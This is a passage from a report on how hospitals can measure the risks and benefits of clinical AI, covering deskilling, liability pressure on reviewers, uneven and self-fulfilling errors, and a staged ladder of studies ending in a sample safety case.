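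They also argue that endoscopists with an average of 27.6 years' experience were unlikely to change much within a few months for unrelated reasons. But it is also hard to believe that such experienced endoscopists lost so much ability in that time because of the AI. If the AI was responsible, it seems more likely that the endoscopists paid less attention on the days without it, though this makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma was missed.

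A Norwegian follow-up found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
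|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced endoscopists, though, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not helped them, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the endoscopists were still using AI on other days when they were tested. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this suggestion less convincing. Half the examination units at one hospital had AI, and detection in colonoscopies done without it did not decline over three years. However, three years of extra practice could have hidden a small loss.

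On this evidence, AI may make some doctors worse at working without it, but lasting loss of skill is unproven. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

A hospital could easily miss a loss of skill among its clinicians, because the AI keeps performance up while it is in use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved more problems than a control group while they had AI, then solved fewer and gave up more often once the researchers took it away. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they later did alone. Neither study tested clinicians.

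Lost skill also weakens oversight. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced readers caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as inexperienced ones. If years of relying on AI reduced very experienced readers to the level of inexperienced ones, they would miss about 80 of every 100 errors instead of 55. They would also agree with the AI more often, which a manager might take as a sign that the product was working well.

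*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun to adopt safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgment. Having doctors do some cases without AI may not be enough to protect their skills. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, so if AI caused the drop, regular practice did not prevent it. There is also little support for keeping AI away from trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, though the study had only six participants. Cases without AI are still useful because they let a hospital measure unaided performance and notice a decline, even if it can't yet prevent one.

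### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

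A doctor who signs off an AI's outputs can end up in a similar position. At three minutes per case, a reviewer can check 160 outputs in an eight-hour day. If 2% are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of those, about two errors a day go out under the reviewer's name, or nearly 400 in a year of 200 working days. Some of these errors are impossible for any reviewer to catch, such as a renewal that was unsafe because of a kidney problem missing from the record.

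Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, told Physicians Practice (2026) that physicians currently bear the primary legal risk because they sign the record and make the decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of disagreeing with an AI through a hypothetical specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while the AI marks it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's view may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it takes time to document and explain, and exposes the specialist to a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right.

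Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) measured this pressure in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* by asking people to judge invented court cases about a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or a non-standard dose, and an AI had either recommended that dose or advised the other one. The table shows how reasonable 1,202 US adults found the doctor's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

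| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated a dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whether or not the dose was standard. Because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, the researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, who likewise rated the non-standard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not deter doctors from using AI. But the finding is a concern for oversight, because it gives reviewers a reason to agree with an AI they doubt. Every scenario ended in harm, so the study can't show how people judge a doctor who saves a patient by overriding the AI.

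Another study, with more than 1,300 participants, suggested that people blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it (summarized in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Records of how the radiologist worked may offer some protection. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found a radiologist at fault for missing a brain bleed after reading the scan once, with the AI's warning already on it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both scenarios, so the second reading reduced the radiologist's liability without helping the patient.

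Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were also less inclined to blame the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital that measures error rates and catch rates could therefore use them to defend its reviewers as well as to improve review. But these experiments did not involve real courts, which may decide differently. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) favours a more basic change, in which policymakers stop assuming that the physician bears final responsibility. Hospitals and developers, after all, decide how many cases a reviewer gets and what the screen shows.

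### Good averages and uneven errors

If an AI is wrong for 30% of patients in a group that makes up one patient in twenty, and for 4% of other patients, its overall error rate is 5.3%, which doesn't show how much higher the group's rate is. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages*, a 2025 review, warns that training data don't represent the whole population, so an AI's decisions are likely to be more accurate for some patients than others.

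Predictions can be equally accurate for two groups and still be unfair to one of them. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a US healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who reviewed only the selected patients would have found people who needed help, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

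In disasters, AI may serve people worst where it has the least information about them. After Hurricane Melissa, AI damage maps showed 96% of the damaged buildings in Black River but only 76% in St. Elizabeth. The 96% excludes buildings hidden by clouds, which were more than half of those in Black River. If damage was as common beneath the clouds as elsewhere, the map showed only about 39% of all damaged buildings there. Ranking emergency calls has the same weakness in a district with few working phones.

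The basic safeguard is to report errors separately for each group, with enough cases to make the figures useful. If 50 of 1,000 test cases come from one group and the AI gets five of those 50 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate in that group runs from 3% to 22%. Testers should therefore include more cases from small groups than a random sample would contain.

Finding the cause can make a large difference. When Obermeyer's team had the algorithm predict a mixture of illness and cost, the disparity fell by 84%. An agency that uses damage maps can send survey teams to areas the images don't show. This should help, but there is less evidence for it, and those areas may also be hard for the teams to reach.

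### Predictions that change what happens

A prediction can also come true because people act on it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped.

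An example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the first group but makes no difference in the second.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
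| Correct predictions, if the model expects only the first group to survive | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and its AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor who followed the untreated patients would see most of them die, as the model predicted.

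Conversely, a useful model can look less accurate. If it warns of heart attacks and doctors prevent them, its predictions turn out wrong. A hospital that judged both models by their accuracy might keep the harmful one and withdraw the useful one.

Comparing predicted with actual survival in each group would give some warning. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting like this one, that a model whose predicted risks match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes. A useful model's predictions should therefore stop matching outcomes once doctors use it, so the hospital has to find out whether patients are doing better or worse than predicted, and why.

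The evidence for this harm is mathematical. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without unusually large treatment effects. The simulations don't show how often this happens in hospitals, but intensive care is a plausible setting. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that denies ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it. Similarly, if a robot labels a living disaster casualty "deceased", the person may go untreated and die, making the label true.

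*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that an AI learning from past cases should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This can work only if some patients with poor predictions still receive treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. This is a much stronger safeguard, because extra deaths among patients whose clinicians used the model would count against it even if its predictions were accurate.

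### Displaced time and dropped safeguards

Clinicians who review the AI's cases have less time for other patients. In the hypothetical service with 10,000 cases a day, raising referrals from 2,000 to 4,000 removed about two more errors but took another 100 hours of review. Clinicians could have used those hours for 400 fifteen-minute appointments, and the patients who miss out on them won't be included in any count of the AI's errors.

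Each alert also takes a little time. The Norwegian endoscopists spent longer withdrawing the camera during the period with AI. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at US veterans' hospitals, half said their AI tool raised too many false alarms, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Some of the extra time may be well spent if endoscopists find more growths, but a hospital should still count it as a drawback, especially since annoyed staff may stop using the tool.

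A formal sign-off can also lead an organisation to drop other safeguards. Suppose an AI writes 100 wrong prescriptions and a pharmacist would catch 50 of them. If a doctor also reviews the prescriptions and independently catches 40% of the errors, 30 get through. But if the hospital drops the pharmacist's check because a doctor now signs everything, 60 get through, ten more than with the pharmacist alone.

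Developers may become less careful in the same way. Toro-Tobon argues that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Regulators can also rely on a doctor's signature, as Utah did when it refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot.

Before launch, a hospital can list its existing checks and keep them all until a planted-error test has shown what each one catches. It can also limit the hours that review takes from other work. These precautions are based on arithmetic rather than trials, but they are a small burden compared with discovering later that the pharmacist was catching most of the errors.

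### The harm of withholding a useful system

Caution about these harms can also hurt patients. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, access to AI improved the decisions that generalists have to make before a specialist replies. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about 76 more of every 1,000 colonoscopies when they had AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which detection rose at veterans' hospitals with the same AI device, whatever the endoscopist's skill. The study couldn't show whether this prevented cancers, but a hospital that refuses such a tool may leave growths in place that its doctors could have removed.

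The harm from waiting can be estimated. Suppose a clinic makes severe errors in the care of 100 of its 1,000 patients a month, and an AI with review would cut that to 70. Studying the AI for six months before anyone uses it would then allow 180 severe errors that the AI would have prevented. If the AI would instead raise the number to 120, the same delay would prevent 120 severe errors, and the study could prevent many more by keeping the AI out of use afterwards. Nobody knows at the start whether the AI will reduce errors or increase them. If the clinic uses the AI for a randomly chosen half of its patients during the study, it halves the harm from waiting in the first case and still learns which case is true.

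Delaying the use of AI does the most harm where specialists are scarce, because the alternative may be no advice. In NOHARM, every model did better than doing nothing. But a place with few specialists also has few people who can catch the AI's errors or take over when it fails, and its patients may differ from those in the training data. Disaster agencies face a similar choice when they consider rejecting remote inspections altogether, as they did after Hurricane Laura.

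A clinic whose patients wait months for a haematologist could reasonably accept an AI that a teaching hospital should refuse. The clinic would still need to test the AI on its own patients first and have somewhere to refer patients the AI can't help.

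## The studies to require before use

A clinic that wants to test an AI on its own patients will often find little published evidence, even if regulators have cleared the product. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

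Even the 34 trials were mostly modest. *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that 28 used accuracy or another proxy for health as their main outcome, and that companies led 32. Twenty-five enrolled no more than 500 people. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

The other devices may still be safe. The search covered ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, so it could have missed trials in other registries, and some low-risk devices may not need a trial. But a hospital can't assume that someone has tested whether a cleared device helps patients.

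### Five studies, from past cases to a trial

A hospital can gather the evidence in five steps, starting with those that put no patient at risk.

| Study | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The AI answers cases that its developers kept out of its training | How often it is wrong on cases like these | Whether it does as well with live, incomplete data |
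| Silent trial | The AI runs on live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output | Its error rate on local patients | How clinicians respond to it |
| Planted-error test | Reviewers check outputs, some of them deliberately wrong | The catch rate and the false override rate | Whether reviewers catch the AI's own errors on a busy day |
| Supervised pilot | Clinicians use the AI with a few hundred patients, and a specialist checks each decision before it takes effect | Whether people use it, and what commonly goes wrong | Rare harms, or whether patients do better than without it |
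| Randomised trial | Chance decides which clinicians or patients get the AI | Whether patients do better | Very rare harms, or the effect of later versions |

The sequence should stop if any step gives a bad result, and a good result justifies only moving to the next step. The silent trial measures the AI's error rate and the planted-error test measures what reviewers do with its errors, so the two results can be combined to predict how many errors the pilot should find.

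Most of these steps have a reporting standard. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) lists TRIPOD+AI for studies that develop or validate a prediction model and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early evaluation in a clinic, SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the plan for a trial, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the report of its results. TRIPOD-LLM is the version of TRIPOD for language models.

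DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI were still the current versions in that August 2026 list. CONSORT-AI added 11 items to the general 2010 CONSORT checklist, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has since revised the general checklist, which now has 30 items. A trial that starts today should follow the 2025 checklist and add the 11 AI items.

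These standards help a buyer by listing what a report should contain, though complete reporting doesn't make a weak study stronger evidence. DECIDE-AI's checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, includes the intended users, the intended patients and current standard practice. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that, under CONSORT-AI, a report should describe how people and the AI interacted, what skills users needed and what kinds of errors occurred.

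### Good scores on past cases

A hospital can test an AI on past cases in a few days. The cases should come from the hospital's own records and be more recent than the model's training data, since a language model may have been trained on published cases and their answers.

The main weakness of past cases is that someone has already chosen which facts to include. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues measured what happens when users have to supply the facts themselves. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the condition and choose what to do about it. Some participants were randomly assigned one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest could use any source they liked.

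| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than those who used other sources. The models could identify the conditions, but participants mostly didn't name them in their answers. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures, so a developer can't replace human participants with an AI that plays the patient.

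All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a model that identifies the condition in 95% of cases has little left to gain in medical knowledge, so a higher exam score wouldn't show that the problem has gone away. Doctors would probably describe a case better than the public does, but the physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues still left many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations out of their plans.

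### Running the AI where nobody acts on it

A silent trial runs the AI on live cases, with their missing test results and badly worded questions. Nobody acts on the output, so the AI's predictions can't be self-fulfilling. The trial can show whether the AI receives its data in time and how many cases would be referred to a clinician at a given threshold.

Silent running can also expose problems with the site. Fosset and colleagues describe an AI for diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting made it reject photographs, and slow internet made it time out. A few weeks of silent running in those clinics would probably have revealed both problems.

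The difficult part is finding out which of the AI's answers were right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 silent trials and found that most reported technical measures, such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site. Clinical records can be a poor guide to the right answer. In *The silent trial*, which tested an AI on kidney ultrasounds, researchers counted a blockage as real if the patient had surgery, although the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgment and the patient's wishes. For a tool that gives advice, the hospital can have specialists answer the same questions without seeing the AI's answers.

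No formal guidance exists on how to run a silent trial, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some. Researchers should decide in advance what they will do if the hidden output reveals an immediate danger to a patient. They should surely warn the clinician, but then they need to record the case separately, because the AI's output has affected care.

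A silent trial of a chatbot can test only its first answer. Doctors don't see that answer, so they can't ask follow-up questions, and the back-and-forth that caused problems in Bean's study remains untested until people use the system.

### What a pilot can find

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, learned a lot from early use of its AI Consult tool, which checks clinical officers' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool's development.

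In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough notes to assess. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda therefore made the second version run automatically. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must read a red warning before continuing. In early testing, red warnings about missing details of the patient's history appeared too often. Acknowledging one warning could also trigger another check while the clinician was still typing, which led to a cycle of pop-ups. Penda fixed both problems. Clinicians could have learned to dismiss the warnings because of them, yet the model's score on past cases would have been the same.

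A pilot should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, because a tool that everyone tries in the first month may be unused by the twelfth. The hospital should record how often clinicians use the tool for eligible patients each month, and ask those who stop using it why.

### How many cases are enough?

Penda's audit found no unsafe advice in 99 cases, but that doesn't mean the rate was zero. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately

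upper bound = 3/n

For 99 cases, the bound is about 3%. In a later study, experts examined 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied the second version's red warnings and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The results don't contradict each other, because the later study examined a different version and red warnings are not typical cases. But the later result would have surprised a hospital that had read the audit as proof of safety.

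The same rule shows how much evidence it takes to exclude rarer harms.

| Cases with no severe harm | Severe harm could still be as common as | Review time at three minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 hours |

A single severe harm raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A hospital that finds one such harm in its first 3,000 cases would need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further harm, to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

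The number of planted errors depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the catch rate. For a margin of error m, it needs at most

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m²

which gives about 96 planted errors for a margin of 10 percentage points and 384 for 5 points. The 0.25 assumes a catch rate of 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. Comparing two groups of reviewers, such as one with critiques and one without, takes about 192 planted errors in each group to measure the difference to within 10 points.

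These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but often they aren't. If one doctor reviews all 96 planted errors, the result measures that doctor's performance. Dividing the errors among 24 doctors gives a better measure of the clinic's, though answers from the same doctor still tend to be similar. Researchers planning a later trial at Penda assumed that this similarity would increase the number of patients they needed by half. With the same adjustment, 3,000 clean cases count as 2,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 1.5 in 1,000.

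This problem is worse in disaster exercises. Ten exercises with 50 casualties each would yield 500 assessments, but smoke in one building could make a robot misjudge everyone inside. For such faults, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 500.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they recognise only 70% of harms, the bound becomes 3/(0.7n), or about 1.4 in 1,000 after 3,000 cases with no recognised harm. And it assumes that the system, its users and its patients stay the same. If the vendor replaces the model after 2,900 cases, the next 100 are the only direct evidence about the new model.

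### A capable tool that doctors stopped using

TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope, shows why a hospital needs to measure the effect of introducing a tool as well as the tool's accuracy. The device records a patient's heartbeat for 15 seconds and checks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. Regulators had approved all three algorithms. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the device and 109 to continue as usual.

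After a year, practices with the stethoscope had not found more heart failure than the other practices. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This intention-to-treat analysis includes every registered patient, whether or not a doctor used the device on them.

Most doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope. Its 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about one a month each. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. According to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one reason was that it added steps to an appointment and worked poorly with the electronic health record.

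The first reports of the trial, in August 2025, had sounded much better. They said that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients who weren't. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. Doctors chose whom to examine, and the researchers could link records for only about half of those patients and then had to find similar patients in the other practices. If doctors used the device on the people they were most worried about, those people would have been diagnosed more often anyway.

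A rough calculation supports Lumley's doubts. The examinations covered at most 1.8% of patients registered at the 96 practices. If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure and the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, total diagnoses would rise by about 2.4%, slightly above the top of the trial's confidence interval. The expected rise should have been even larger, because the device was for people with symptoms such as breathlessness. The device may well help some patients, but it probably multiplies diagnoses by less than 2.33.

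More diagnoses would not have been enough to show that the device did more good than harm. About two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. A trial that counted only new diagnoses would not measure the worry and extra tests those people went through.

### Better notes but no clear gain for patients

Clinicians did use Penda's tool, and its first large study looked promising. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the second version of AI Consult. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

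One weakness of this study is that the physicians judged care from the notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. Several authors also worked for Penda or OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients benefited, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

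| Result | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). There was good reason to adjust, because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics with many AI patients, the raw comparison would be unfair to the tool. Still, a result that changes direction when adjusted is not firm evidence of benefit.

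The tool improved the notes. Experts were significantly more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when a clinician had used it. So the earlier finding held up in a randomised trial, but the better notes did not lead to a measurable improvement in patients' health.

Clinicians' response to the warnings may partly explain this. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice with red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. They followed it partly in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The experts judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified, so it seems that much of the tool's good advice was wasted.

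The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers chose the sample size by assuming the tool would halve treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a warning system in clinics that already had regular audits. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take nearly five times as many patients. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. They attributed no harm to the tool, but they warn that this does not prove it is as safe as ordinary care.

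This trial doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of, say, finding high blood pressure. The quality of advice makes more difference to patients with a serious illness. A trial in these patients would also need fewer people, because bad outcomes are more common among them.

### Choosing the comparator

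The comparator is what would happen to the same patients without the AI. A hospital can choose it by asking what those patients would get next month if the hospital turned the AI down. TRICORDER used routine care, and Penda used the same record software with the AI switched off. Bean's control group could use any source, which is realistic because people without a medical chatbot still search the internet.

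Doctors in a control group may also be using AI. Most surveyed US physicians already use it for some task, so ordinary care at many hospitals now includes chatbots. Banning them in the control group at those hospitals would compare AI with a way of working that no longer exists there. It's better to let the control doctors work as they normally do and record what they use.

A simpler tool may also be an option. Before AI Consult, Penda built decision trees into its record software, with reminders for common conditions. Together with other improvements, these helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. For a clinic with no such tools, it may be fairest to test an expensive AI against a set of reminders.

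Doing nothing, which every model in NOHARM beat, is a fair comparator only where patients would otherwise get no advice at all.

If the alternative to the AI's answer is a specialist's reply in six weeks, the study has to follow patients from the day the family doctor asks the question. Starting on the day the reply arrives would leave out anyone who became seriously ill while waiting, and would make relying on the specialist look safer than it is.

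### Matching the evidence to the danger

Running all five studies for every tool would leave less time to study the tools that need it most. How much evidence to require depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it in time, and how much the AI does without a person. Fosset and colleagues would let a low-risk model that has already done well at other sites go straight from a feasibility study to monitored use, and would reserve the trials for new or high-risk models. The table applies the same idea to four uses.

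| Use | Consequences of an error | Who acts | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing hay fever tablets | Usually mild and easy to reverse | AI alone | Past cases, silent trial, pilot |
| Advising a family doctor about blood counts | Sometimes severe, often reversible at follow-up | A doctor who can't fully check the advice | All five studies |
| Renewing blood thinners | Severe and sometimes irreversible | AI alone | All five studies, plus about 30,000 supervised renewals without severe harm if the limit is 1 in 10,000 |
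| Ranking disaster casualties | Severe and irreversible within minutes | A medic who follows the ranking | Past cases, exercises randomised to run with or without the AI, and a silent run in a real disaster |

For blood thinners, the number of supervised renewals depends on the limit the hospital sets. The hospital could base that limit on how often patients are severely harmed when doctors renew the same drugs.

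Organisers of disaster exercises can randomly choose which medics get the robots' reports. In a real disaster, an agency can instead run a new mapping system without showing anyone its output, and later compare its maps with a ground survey. Withholding the maps takes some discipline when people are desperate for information. If the existing maps fail completely, an untested map may be better than none, provided its users know it is untested.

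### Do models change too fast for trials?

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI. A trial often takes years from planning to publication, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Medicine changes too. When experts adopted a new definition of sepsis in 2016, models built on the old one were predicting something doctors no longer called sepsis. A model that works in one hospital may also fail in another, so a trial at the first doesn't show that the model will work at the second.

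These are real problems, but the Penda trial suggests that enrolling and following patients is not always the slow part. The trial enrolled all its patients in less than three months, between April and July 2025, and followed each for 14 days. The journal received the paper in December 2025 and accepted it in June 2026. A hospital running such a trial for its own use could have had the results in autumn 2025.

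Some findings from an old trial also still apply to new models. Doctors abandoned the AI stethoscope because it added work to a short appointment, and a more accurate algorithm would have added just as much. The Penda trial used GPT-4o, so it is weaker evidence about today's models, but clinicians who act on only part of a warning from one model may do the same with the next.

A hospital also cannot assume that a newer model is better, since BLUEmed, the system that looks for errors in clinical notes, became less accurate with one. If models change faster than anyone can test them, that is as good a reason to slow the updates as to drop the tests.

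Fosset and colleagues propose adaptive platform trials, which keep running while the treatments in them change. A new version of the AI is added as another group, and an old one is dropped when it is no longer relevant. The trial's rules specify in advance which changes the developer may make and when to withdraw a version that seems to harm a particular group of patients. But each version gets fewer patients, so a developer that updates every month may never have enough patients to judge any of them.

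The case for randomising seems stronger than the objection when the AI's advice could cause severe harm. Hospitals rarely introduce a tool everywhere on the same day, so they can let chance decide which clinics get it first. This costs little more than an ordinary rollout if the outcomes are already in patients' records, as they were in TRICORDER. After a small update, a hospital can repeat the silent trial and the planted-error test, but it should randomise again if the update changes what clinicians see or how much the AI does alone.

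### A one-page safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It brings the five studies together so that someone who worked on none of them can see what the approval depends on. The example below uses invented results for an invented tool that answers family doctors' questions about abnormal blood counts.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
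| Claim | Adults with an abnormal blood count who are not acutely ill come to less serious harm within 90 days if their family doctor uses version 2.1 of the tool |
| Comparator | The family doctor decides alone and waits six weeks for a haematologist's reply |
| Past cases | Severe errors in 15 of 500 answers (3%) |
| Silent trial | Severe errors in 40 of 1,000 answers to live questions (4%) |
| Planted-error test | Doctors caught 120 of 200 severe errors (60%) and replaced 4 of 400 right answers with a severe error (1%) |
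| Pilot | Haematologists checked 300 plans before anyone acted on them and stopped 8 (2.7%). Doctors still used the tool for 70% of eligible questions in the sixth month |
| Randomised trial | Serious harm to 100 of 2,000 patients with the tool (5%) and 140 of 2,000 without it (7%). No deaths due to the tool's advice |
| Not tested | Children, pregnant patients and emergencies |
| Conditions of use | Doctors have five minutes for each answer and can telephone a haematologist the same day. Any new version needs new tests |
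| Decision | The medical director approves the tool for clinics where the wait is at least six weeks |

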